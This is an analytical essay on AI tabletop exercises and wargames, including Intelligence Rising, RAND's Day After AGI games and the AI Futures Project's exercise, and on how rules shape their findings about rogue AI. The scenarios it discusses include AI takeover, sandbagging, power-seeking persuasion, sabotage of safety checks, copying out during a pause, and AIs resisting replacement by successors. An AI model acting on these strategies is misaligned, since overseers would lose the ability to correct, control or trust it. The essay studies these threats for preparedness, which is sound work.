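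Some plans are also harder to judge than others. In his interview with Lux Capital, Banks says that games model physical events much more reliably than political ones, because designers know the range of a weapon but have no agreed way to measure national will. Facilitators likewise have no figure to look up for whether an AI could persuade a general's staff to distrust one another, and a cautious facilitator may reject that plan.

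Even so, it is often right to ask the AI player for an explanation. If the AI player can win by announcing that the AI thinks of something, the facilitator has assumed the result, and the other players learn nothing about what to guard against. The players in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* largely agreed after their game that the AI would probably win, perhaps by "something we'd never even think of", but the game had not tested that opinion.

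### When play stops and who counts as winning

An exercise has to end on time, and designers want the last turn to contain real choices, so they have reason to stop while the humans still have some power. Smith and colleagues designed RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises to be "lightweight", with two turns in two hours. Play stops after the participants give their second round of advice, and nobody works out whether the advice would succeed. Early versions of Intelligence Rising typically ran until radically transformative AI emerged, meaning AI that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Most of the play therefore took place before the most capable systems existed.

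Ending an exercise early gives the AI less time to build on its gains. Access to one company's network in the spring may lead to access to ten more by the summer. The length of the exercise matters even if the AI never gets stronger. If it has a 10 per cent chance of taking control in each turn, the humans will stay in control through a four-turn exercise about 66 per cent of the time and a twelve-turn exercise about 28 per cent of the time. A finding that the humans were still in control at the end therefore means little unless readers also know how long they had to hold out. The early ending does no harm in RAND's exercise, which had no winner, as long as readers treat the report as an account of what officials wanted to know and have ready.

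Victory rules can help the humans as well. In Lux Capital's *The challenges of complex risks in game design*, the firm's Danny Crichton tells another designer, Randy Lubin, that he wants everyone to have a chance of winning but finds this hard to combine with realism. In a Lux game about Chinese electric vehicles, the players acting as mayors have almost no chance if the others are even remotely competent, because real mayors have little power over the outcome. Lubin replies that balance matters less than giving every player interesting decisions. He suggests scoring the mayors against what a mayor could normally expect to achieve.

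Scoring players against the expected result, as in historical wargames, does not weaken the opponent. In an AI exercise, a President could win on points by evacuating more cities than expected, even if the AI took over the country.

Other techniques Lubin describes change the events of the game. He often wants secrets to leak, so that a player's edge lasts only a round or two before competitors catch up. He also talks about putting a "thumb on the scale" when the game jumps forward in time, and about "random" events that the designers have sometimes chosen beforehand. Lubin is discussing business and policy games, and real companies do copy each other. But if a facilitator did the same in an exercise where a misaligned AI had found a flaw in its developer's monitoring, the flaw would leak after a round or two, and the humans would appear to have caught the AI.

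### Why a tuned win rate is not evidence

Suppose the AI wins nine of the first ten test runs of a new exercise, and the testers say it feels hopeless. The designer gives the humans an extra action each turn and makes data centres easier to shut down. After a few more changes, the humans win five runs out of ten, and the designer is satisfied. The published report says that humans contained the AI in half of the runs.

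The 50 per cent win rate is not evidence about AI, because the designer would have kept changing the rules until they reached it. If the AI in the first draft had been twice as dangerous, the designer would have made more changes and reached the same rate. The same objection applies if a designer expects the AI to win nine times in ten and adjusts the rules until it does. That exercise has no playability bias, but its win rate only reflects what the designer already believed.

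A tuned exercise can still be informative in other ways. If the humans needed three months' warning and a reliable off switch to reach even odds, that shows something about how the designer thinks AI works, provided the designer kept a record of the earlier versions. Comparisons between runs may also be useful. If the humans win half the time without international inspections and 70 per cent of the time with them, the designer did not set the 20-point difference directly, though its size may still depend on the tuning. Against the AI from the first draft, the same inspections might have raised the humans' chances only from 10 per cent to 12.

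Tuning can also happen gradually and without a plan. A facilitator who remembers that the last group was miserable may rule a little more generously for the next one. Nobody has shown that the designers of the published AI exercises aim for an even split, so the objection applies to a win rate only when there is reason to think the designers tuned it.

### A toy example: what does a cap on actions cost the AI?

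In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI has many plans for taking control, and each has an independent 0.1 probability of success. If failures have no consequences, the probability that at least one of *n* plans succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27 per cent for three plans and 88 per cent for twenty. A rule that limits the AI to three plans would therefore make it likely to lose a game that it would probably win with twenty.

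Now suppose the AI tries its plans one after another, and each failed plan has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it and ending its campaign. The AI can try another plan only if the last one failed and nobody noticed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Its chance of success with three plans is 0.1 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63²), or about 20 per cent. With twenty plans it is about 27 per cent, and even an unlimited number would hardly raise it further, because an AI that hasn't succeeded by then will almost certainly have been caught.

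| Chance that a failed plan exposes the AI | Success with three plans | Success with twenty plans | Cost of the cap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 88% | 61 |
| 5% | 26% | 66% | 40 |
| 10% | 25% | 52% | 27 |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 7 |

The AI loses 61 points to the same cap if nobody ever notices a failure, but only 7 if people notice 30 per cent of them. So a critic who thinks the cap ruins an exercise and a designer who thinks it hardly matters could agree about how clever the AI is but disagree about how often people would notice its failures. That depends on security teams and monitoring software as much as on the AI.

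The result also depends on the AI trying its plans one at a time. An AI with many copies might launch all twenty at once, before anyone had noticed the first failure, and its chance of success would go back up to 88 per cent. In that case, an exercise that restored the AI's many copies but still limited it to one plan at a time would greatly understate its chance of success.

Two other changes to the assumptions make the cap less important. First, plans may differ in quality, and a sensible player would use the best ones first. If the three best plans each have a 10 per cent chance of success and the other seventeen have only 1 per cent, the full set of twenty succeeds 39 per cent of the time when failures have no consequences, compared with 27 per cent for the best three. Second, the plans' outcomes may be correlated. Suppose that one time in ten the humans' defences are so poor that any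 plan would work, and that otherwise none would. The AI's chance is then 10 per cent whether it has three plans or twenty.

### Which of these limits could no exercise escape?

One way to separate the effects of playability from those of human ignorance is to imagine the same designers running the same exercise with a month to spare, plenty of facilitators and players who don't mind losing. Any distortion that would disappear under these conditions comes from the need to keep the exercise playable, and the rest comes from the limits of what people know or can imagine.

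| Rule | AI advantage it reduces | What happens with ample time and patient players |
|---|---|---|
| A human invents the AI's plans | Skill and planning | Most of the loss remains |
| Everyone gets equal turns | Speed | The loss shrinks a lot, since the AI's team can work for days on each hour of the cabinet's time |
| Each team has a cap on actions | Numbers | The loss disappears if there are enough facilitators |
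| One player acts for all the copies | Numbers and division of labour | The loss shrinks, though fifty players are still not a million copies |
| Only explained plans count | Planning | Part of the loss remains, because some plans may be beyond human understanding |
| Play ends early | Access that builds up over time | The loss disappears |
| Victory rules keep the humans in contention | Access and an early lead | The loss disappears |

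Most of the seven rules therefore follow largely from playability. The most important exception is the use of a human to invent the AI's plans. A committee writing a forecast would also have to rely on humans for this, even though it has no players to entertain. Extra time helps a little, since a team of security experts with a week will find attacks that one person with twenty minutes would miss. Nobody knows how much closer this would bring their plans to those of a superintelligence.

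In the toy example, the unavoidable loss can easily be the larger one. When 30 per cent of failures expose the AI, raising the number of plans from three to twenty adds 7 percentage points to its chance of success. Keeping three plans but raising each plan's chance of working from 10 per cent to 30 increases the AI's overall chance from 20 per cent to 52. Where defenders are good at noticing failures, an organiser could remove every concession to playability and still badly understate an AI that plans much better than people do.

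Designers who can't name a superintelligence's winning plan can still estimate how likely it is to have one, so ignorance doesn't force them to understate the AI. A designer who puts that chance at one in five per turn could roll a die for it, and the AI would sometimes win by a method that nobody at the table could describe. Designers might refuse to do this because they have no basis for choosing one in five rather than one in fifty, which is a limit of their knowledge. They might also refuse because players would hate to lose to an unexplained dice roll and would have nothing to discuss afterwards, which is a concern about playability. If designers believe that such plans exist but count only the ones people can explain, playability bias may account for part of the gap between their beliefs and their results.

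## What do exercises show when nobody plays the AI?

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, every player acts for a government or a company. Nobody plays the AI, which is a technology the teams develop. It takes no turns and makes no plans, so most of the rules that could weaken an AI player don't affect it. Its strength depends largely on a chart of future technologies and a dice roll at the end. In the exercises RAND runs for officials, a script sets the AI's strength.

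### How Intelligence Rising works

The game grew out of a free-form role-play that three researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Avin and colleagues reproduce the closing bulletin from an early game in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment has reached 17.1 per cent, China is about to send the first 10,000 people to a small city on Mars, and somebody has built an AI with general intelligence. Sources are between 25 and 75 per cent confident that the AI is safe, but it does nothing in the bulletin.

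Later versions added rules but still gave the AI no player. There are four or more teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Each two-year turn goes roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. An action can be almost anything, such as poaching researchers, signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan.
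3. Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. Teams can keep their research or their policy actions secret.
4. The facilitator works out all the results together, drawing on dice and on each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and then describes the new state of the world.

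Avin and colleagues found that players could feel overwhelmed by the many projects in the first technology tree and choose at random, or take the first project that seemed good enough. The later tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which teams can spend actions to reduce. If they don't, global stability falls. It starts at seven out of ten and has often dropped to two or three by the fourth turn.

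Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree, either as a single system that pursues goals or as a broad collection of AI services. A team that deploys either one must pass a safety check, which is a dice roll. Teams have separate victory conditions but can all lose together, and the story ends badly if any team's system turns out to be unsafe.

The safety check allows for a catastrophe that nobody at the table could have invented, but whether one occurs depends on the odds set for the roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed slightly in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, but their discussion includes neither the odds nor how often the roll came out safe. A facilitator who thinks the AI would almost certainly be unsafe might still set even odds, because a predictable result would make a poor end to the game. Nobody has shown that this happened,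 but an outsider would need to know both the odds and the facilitators' beliefs to check.

The players also get no practice at dealing with a misaligned AI. It never lies to its developers or behaves oddly in a test, so the players have no warning signs to notice. They can fund safety research beforehand, but the outcome then depends on a roll.

### What three facilitators remembered of 43 runs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 runs held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Most of their evidence is what the game's three senior facilitators remembered. After each run, the facilitators were meant to complete a form describing the main events and rating how much each of eleven themes had featured. They did so for only 17 of the 43 runs. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the runs.

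Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated the runs, gave each of the three facilitators a file of their own forms. Each then separately listed what policymakers should know, which storylines kept recurring and how the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers.

Making separate lists was a sensible precaution, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years and acknowledge that their recollections are not independent. They mostly give frequencies in words such as "often" and "usually", which are enough to identify a recurring storyline but much too vague to calculate how often humanity survived.

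One of those storylines is a tie, with several teams often reaching radically transformative AI on the last turn. The length of the turns may explain some of these ties. If one company finishes in January and its rival in November of the following year, the game can count them as finishing together, even though 22 months would be an enormous lead in a real race. The facilitator could also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which would help teams that had fallen behind.

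Ties make the ending more dangerous because each team rolls separately for safety. If each system has an independent 70 per cent chance of being safe, the game ends well 70 per cent of the time with one deployment, 49 per cent with two, and 34 per cent with three. But real companies that rely on the same published safety methods could all succeed or fail together, in which case a second deployment would add little risk. Separate rolls could therefore overstate the danger of a tie, though they would be about right if the companies worked in secret and used different methods.

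Most of the runs ended with a dice roll for the survival of humanity. Races led to rushed negotiations, broken agreements or fighting in the closing minutes, and then to the roll. The facilitators typically called for one even when every party had kept to a treaty, because a treaty doesn't guarantee that the AI will be safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say we should all find it unacceptable to leave the future to chance in this way. That may well be right, but the runs can't establish it, because the designers built the roll into the game. The roll represents their own uncertainty about whether anyone will know how to make such a system safe, and no number of runs could show whether that level of uncertainty is right.

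### What a pause does when the AI cannot act

Players often averted catastrophe by pausing AI development before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, which gave them time to check that the technology was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic", and their other observations support this doubt. No team with radically transformative AI ready delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every run. In the few runs where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually cheated.

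A second reason for doubt is that nobody plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, a pause stops the danger along with the research, because an unfinished AI can't do anything. But if a company already had a misaligned AI on its servers when the pause began, the AI could use the pause to copy itself elsewhere, or to secretly sabotage the safety checks it was helping with. The players would have to contain it as well as stop building its successor. So even if governments could agree to a pause, it might work less well in reality than in the game.

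This doesn't make the result an example of playability bias. The designers built a game about rivalry between states and companies, and may have left out a scheming AI because it wasn't their subject. But these runs are not evidence that a pause would contain a misaligned AI.

### Which findings the rules built in

Governments in the game nearly always fell behind the companies. The designers intended this to happen unless governments acted early, so the result partly reflects the design. The limit of two policy actions adds to the effect. It constrains only people, because the AI has no actions to limit, and a government that can do only two things in two years will look slow beside almost any technology.

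How the governments used their two actions is more informative, because the players chose them freely. American teams put a lot of their effort into elections. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale or build radically transformative AI. If a designer raised the cap to ten actions, governments might still use all ten on older problems.

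The game can also show some effects of AI advantage when people own the AI. Some projects on the technology tree, such as the automatic discovery of software flaws, directly affect cyber power. Cyber power was one of the most important resources in the game because, by the end of a run, the teams with the most of it could often steal their rivals' AI. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the runs. An AI that hacks better than humans thus gives its government an advantage over others. This is useful to explore, and it requires no AI player as long as the AI does what its owners want.

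In quite a few runs, the side losing the race attacked the side about to win. The facilitators say running the game has made them much more worried about this kind of war. Such a war could start even if the AI weren't powerful, as long as the losing side believed it would be and feared living under a rival who controlled it. The finding would therefore probably hold even if the designers' rating of the AI were far off, but it depends on players behaving like real leaders when no real lives are at stake.

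Players often objected to a scenario in which a single company becomes rich enough to capture the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the East India Company came to dominate much of its world in the 1700s. They think the objection could reflect either a sound sense of how markets work or difficulty imagining something so far from the players' own experience. Facilitators have to keep players' trust, which makes such objections hard to dismiss. But a facilitator who backs down whenever players find an outcome absurd will end up with futures that resemble the present, and may rule out outcomes that a very capable AI could produce.

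### A concession that turned out to be more accurate

Playability changed Intelligence Rising in at least one way that its designers have described. When they built the first structured version in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. The faster schedule also kept the governments and their quarrels fairly familiar. If transformative AI arrived in 2050 or 2100, players would have to role-play the politics of a world that nobody can describe. Avin and colleagues add that the faster schedule made the game more engaging and dramatic. In their 2020 paper, they called it a bias and said they mentioned it in every discussion after a game.

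By 2024 the sped-up schedule had turned out to be closer to reality than the designers' own estimates.

The schedule was biased relative to what the designers believed in 2019, partly for the sake of playability. The bias made the schedule more accurate only by luck, since the designers' wish to keep the politics familiar has nothing to do with how fast AI improves. Another designer who changes the timeline to suit the players could just as easily make it less accurate.

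This error made the game harder. To meet the players' needs, the designers chose a faster schedule, which makes the AI more dangerous because governments have less time to prepare.

### Robot Insurgency: a crisis without a result

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises leave out the AI player in a different way. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US President, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants hear about a crisis, discuss what to do and make recommendations.

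Smith and colleagues report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025. RAND designed the format for 10 to 16 people. Fifty people took part in total, including 17 current or former government officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried out the attack. The agents have now spread through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They have no known motives and don't communicate.

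RAND wrote the second turn beforehand. If one group recommended switching off every robot in the country and another spent the same hour preparing for war with China, both would then be told that, a week later, the agents are taking over factories. The team made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, but Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone adjudicating a response. At the end, the participants look back on their earlier advice.

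Many participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the exercise didn't test whether the AI would win. In the scenario, the agents had already spread around the world, and the participants reasonably concluded that it was too late to do much. Nobody asked them whether AI agents could really spread that far in a week without being stopped, though much of the AI's advantage comes from the agents' spread.

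The comment does show that people can despair in this format. Because nobody wins or loses, RAND did not have to balance the sides. It could describe an AI of any strength and still have a good discussion.

The participants still need to hold a meeting, which limits what the AI can do to them. In the week between turns, the agents take over factories but leave the President's advisers free to gather, receive briefings and make recommendations. In one run, participants pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If the designers agreed, they made the AI less disruptive than they believed it would be so that the second turn could take place. But an AI with unknown motives might have no reason to compromise telecommunications, and Smith and colleagues don't say what they expected it to do.

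The exercise is much better at showing what officials would argue about. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to prepare for a fight, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they first needed to find out who was responsible. This problem doesn't depend much on how clever the AI is, because even a fairly weak one could push two governments towards war if each blamed the other.

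Participants also listed what they would want ready, including secure communications, backups for food and finance systems, a private channel to Beijing and ways to shut down particular machines. Their ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They did not have to work out how such a weapon would affect the AI or everything else nearby.

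Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants might have some of these capabilities, such as a quick way to identify the attacker, and hope to learn which ones help. Without adjudication, the runs could show only that the discussion changes when officials know who attacked them. To test whether a shutdown switch would stop the AI, someone would have to decide how the AI responds when officials press the switch.

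### Where the AI's strength is left to the participants

RAND says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of these simulations. Its reports on three of the scenarios cover only 20 runs in total. In the other two scenarios, people control the AI or compete to build it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race between the United States and China to build AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion, without announcing it, trying to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company that believes it has just built AGI asks the government for help. The participants had to decide for themselves how much getting there first would be worth. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead recommended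 more aggressive action. Those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

In Two Moonshots, AI advantage comes from the participants, who arrive with a view of how powerful AGI would be and base their advice on it. The runs can show how strongly policy depends on that view, but not whose view is right.

In Viral Uplift, the third scenario Shenk and colleagues report on, the AI is a tool. A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to make similar weapons. A main question for participants was whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely. Their top priority was better monitoring for outbreaks. It would also help against natural diseases, so this advice holds up fairly well even if the scenario overstates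 or understates what AI can do.

Rich Girven, who works on the series, writes that its goal "is not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, leaving out adjudication is reasonable. A two-hour discussion that needs no preparation can reach many more officials than a week-long wargame, and RAND can compare what different groups say. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also combines observations from five exercises with interviews and existing research to suggest what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks.

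### Other exercises for governments and companies

Governments have also held AI exercises. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, hosted a full day of work on possible futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that day, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

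ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026) describes a scripted simulation of a four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation by people using AI. Officials, security agencies and businesses advised ministers in three stages. The think tank concluded that such attacks can spread within hours, while government agencies usually take days or weeks to coordinate. Participants tended to stay within their own agencies, even though the facilitators had told them they could work together.

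That gap in speed would presumably be larger if an AI ran the attack, but the exercise couldn't show how much harm the gap would do. The organisers fed events to the participants through situation reports, and they admit that this design, which they blame on a lack of time, didn't allow agile responses. An attacker who works in hours would have acted several times while the agencies were talking. In his opening remarks, Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces had warned against scenarios that are "too scripted, too comfortable, or too predictable".

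General Eubank, who took the motto that speed wins from the US Army's exercise on AI-driven cyberattacks, said the biggest lesson was that the Army had to decide how much risk it would accept in using AI agents (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some attacks might come so fast that the military would need to let its own agents make decisions that only people make today. Doing so could be wise against a human enemy, but it could make a crisis caused by misaligned AI worse, because the defenders' agents might share the attackers' faults. To explore that risk, an exercise would need somebody to decide how the defending agents behave.

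Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also rehearsed for a public and political revolt after a "catastrophic AI event", most likely a cyberattack, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which was relaying a report by Axios. These rehearsals start from the catastrophe and explore how people will react to it. A company could learn a good deal about political anger this way, but almost nothing about whether it could have stopped the attack.

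### What adjudication adds, and what it doesn't

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which the players' defences could fail. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran it in July 2026 for members of two committees of the House of Representatives, who played the American government during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

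Each side placed tokens on ten possible targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their tokens widely. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later moved on to logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

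Unlike RAND's participants, these players found out what their choices led to, but the token rule strongly influenced those outcomes. To win a target, the attacker needs three more tokens than the defenders have there. If each side had 30 tokens, winning all ten targets would take 60, and the five least defended would take at most 30. An attacker who could see the defence before attacking could therefore always win at least five targets. CSIS doesn't give the real totals, and Red Kraken had to predict some of the American moves, so this example only illustrates how a simple rule can favour the attacker.

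CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing. A single game can't establish that, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done. An AI made the decisions, but it was standing in for human commanders, and the rules limited it to one set of attacks per move. However quickly it planned its next attack, the Americans would still get their turn first.

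## What happens when a person plays the AI?

In the CSIS exercise, an AI stood in for Chinese commanders, whereas the AI Futures Project has a person stand in for the AI. Unlike a script or a dice roll, a person can lie, bargain, wait for a better moment and change plans when the other players do something unexpected. But the AI can't be cleverer than whoever plays it.

### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

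The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. It takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

The game begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. The setting comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast *AI 2027*, which defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the forecast, superintelligence arrives that December, so the humans have eight or nine months to act. A four-hour game has time for at most eight half-hour rounds.

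Starting in April also gives the people playing governments something to do. The designers think major governments are unlikely to intervene before a company has automated its research engineers, but will consider extreme moves afterwards. If the exercise opened a year earlier, the player acting as President might have little to do for the first few rounds.

One detail of the opening may favour playability more directly. In the forecast, China steals an AI called Agent-2 in February 2027, and the superhuman coder is its successor, Agent-3. In the project's description of the exercise, China seems to have stolen the coder itself. If so, China starts the exercise closer behind the Americans than it is in the forecast, which gives the person playing China a stronger position. But the description is only a few sentences long and may just be loosely worded.

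The setting has also changed over time. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version whose scenario opens in January 2028, when the new AI works like a remote employee. It matches the company's best engineers at coding and human experts in a widening range of other tasks. An AI with broader skills can do more in the first round, so a result from one version may not hold in the other.

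The dice can give the AI aligned goals, misaligned ones or a mixture. In June 2025, Adler published an account of playing the AI. His roll meant that the AI wasn't evil, but he was supposed to have it put self-preservation ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

The project describes the endings only in general terms. Most runs end when somebody develops superintelligence. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war. The project does not seem to have published its rules or a count of how often each ending occurred. Readers have asked for the rules in online discussions, and anyone who wants to run the exercise fills in a form.

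A count of endings alone would be hard to interpret because dice determine the AI's goals. Suppose the AI is misaligned in half the runs and takes control in 80 per cent of those, but never takes control when it is aligned. Humans would then stay in control in 60 per cent of all runs, which sounds fairly reassuring even though they would usually lose to a misaligned AI. Readers would need to know the AI's goals in each run as well as the result.

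Most runs end when superintelligence arrives, so the person playing the AI spends most of the session playing something weaker. Casting a person in the role is therefore more reasonable than it may seem, since a clever person with some knowledge of AI can portray a system about as capable as themselves fairly well. The portrayal gets worse in the later rounds, but the exercise usually ends before the AI is far more capable than its player.

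### One player and 300,000 copies

In the forecast, the leading company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. In one month, the copies would do 1.25 million years of thinking at human speed, which one player has half an hour to represent.

That comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage in research. In the forecast, all this labour speeds up progress in AI methods only about fiftyfold, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The comparison may be more accurate for other kinds of plan. An AI trying to turn a minister against a colleague can think through thousands of approaches without running any experiments.

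A facilitator can simply rule that the AI's research has succeeded, but if the player doesn't think of blackmailing the minister, nobody gets blackmailed.

The player can give the AI hidden intentions. In one run, the American AI was aligned, but only its player knew. Whenever the Western players tried to find out what the AI could do, its player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been holding back to give the world a smooth transition.

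This episode could not have happened in Intelligence Rising, because that game's AI does nothing between the research phase and the safety roll. The episode's lesson is that developers who see an AI hiding its abilities may not be able to tell whether its reason is good or bad, and this holds even if the person playing the AI is a weak strategist.

### Two runs that ended in easy victories

One player has compared two runs that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. In the first, the player acting as the US government was far more alarmed and competent than the organisers expect the real government to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

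In the second run, which the players called "Optimal China", China was the alarmed and competent government. It regarded human extinction and American dominance of AI as equally unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise the Americans will probably win the race. In the first run, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose Washington and would not back it. When China asks for a pause, it has very little to offer a United States that is ahead and isn't worried about losing control.

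Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early. He wanted to try the scenario again to see whether China could win. He agreed that its position was difficult, and the late start gave it little time.

His reply shows that a single run can settle little. The AIs may have won because China's position was hopeless, or because the person playing China was too timid. Dice also set the AI's goals in each run, so the AI in the second run may have been more hostile. With one run of each kind, nobody can separate these causes. The bargaining argument is still good, but it rests on America's lead in computing power, and the game adds no evidence for it.

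The first run is especially relevant to policy because it resembled a plan that the organisers support. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to spend roughly a decade developing AI more slowly and openly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. An easy human victory under something like Plan A might therefore look like evidence for the plan.

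It supports a narrower claim, because the run assumed an American government that wants a pause and can organise one, which is probably the hardest part. Plan A presents itself as a proposal rather than a prediction, so it is reasonable to explore what would follow if a government adopted it. But the ease of the victory is not evidence of how likely such a government is.

In Intelligence Rising a pause freezes the AI completely, while here the person playing the AI could try to get around it, so the humans' success means somewhat more. However, in the session that *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts, the humans lost even after they had unplugged the AI's servers worldwide.

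Neither of the two runs was close. An organiser who wanted every session to be evenly matched would presumably have helped the losing side, as the controllers did at Millennium Challenge, but there is no sign of that here. This is mild evidence that the organisers didn't balance the game during the sessions, though they may have adjusted the starting state beforehand.

### How the AIs won

In the second run, the AIs relied heavily on persuasion. They could effectively take over the world this way while they were no better at it than a very persuasive human. Past a certain point, everyone with power needs an AI adviser to keep up with others who have one. The AIs then used every quarrel between humans to advance their own goals.

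Persuasion also made a fairly obedient AI dangerous. AI companies write specifications that set out how their models should behave, and the players used OpenAI's real one as a reference. An AI might faithfully follow each version of its specification and still influence the people who write it to make the next version suit the AI's values.

The companies' safety tests missed the problem in this run because they mostly checked for outrageous behaviour. The AI sought power but had ethical limits, so it would have avoided such behaviour. The player who described the run didn't know of any good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

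The same player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. In a tabletop game, the AI's player can simply say that the AI has won over a general, and the facilitator has to decide whether to believe it. If facilitators accept such claims too easily, the exercise makes the AI stronger than it should be. Someone who played another AI tabletop game noticed that its outcome depended heavily on when the AIs became superhumanly persuasive. So a single assumption, which players and facilitators have little evidence for, may decide who wins.

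That second player was also struck by how strongly the game pulled people towards trusting the AIs and hoping for the best. That tendency is more informative than the persuasion itself, because the humans at the table made that choice. The format may still partly explain it, since trusting the AI is an easy way to get through a crowded turn.

Another assumption is that many AIs can be treated as one faction. A reader of the account expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, since copies of one model behave differently under different instructions. A participant replied that the players had tried to represent this. In the game, computing power was so concentrated that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 per cent of it. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. They all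 had roughly the same instructions, so it made sense to treat them as one faction.

Grouping the AIs makes the exercise playable, but it could distort the result in either direction. It makes the AI side weaker because one person can't use the abilities of a million copies. It could also make the AI side stronger, because a million copies might disagree with each other about strategy and a single player won't. The AI's player did have AIs with different instructions come into conflict, which reduces the second distortion without removing it.

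Some of what happened barely depended on the AI's strength. Missiles with conventional warheads destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important because its monthly chip production was now much larger relative to the world's remaining computing power. Suppose Taiwan adds three units a month to a world stock of 100. If an attack destroys 70 units, the island's monthly output rises from 3 per cent of the stock to 10 per cent. An official might not have thought of this before the exercise, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

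### AIs that wouldn't build their successors

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AIs building better AIs. In one of the exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they more or less refused to do this because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences they were supposed to create.

The refusal makes sense. An AI that wants to keep pursuing its own goals has the same problem as its developers, because a more capable successor might want something else. Readers who discussed the episode disagreed about how far the argument goes:

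- One thought that competition would push AIs forward just as it pushes companies. An AI that holds back may expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway, and training may favour AIs that believe their methods are good enough.
- Another replied that many humans race because they aren't sure the danger is real. A more capable AI would be better able to judge the danger, and might also find it easier to coordinate with other AIs.
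- A third pointed out that an AI slightly smarter than humans might solve the control problem and then have no reason to refuse.

The forecast's own position is close to the third. Agent-4 quietly slows research that would lead to its replacement, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to the company. The forecast calls this a difficult technical problem and assumes Agent-4 can solve it.

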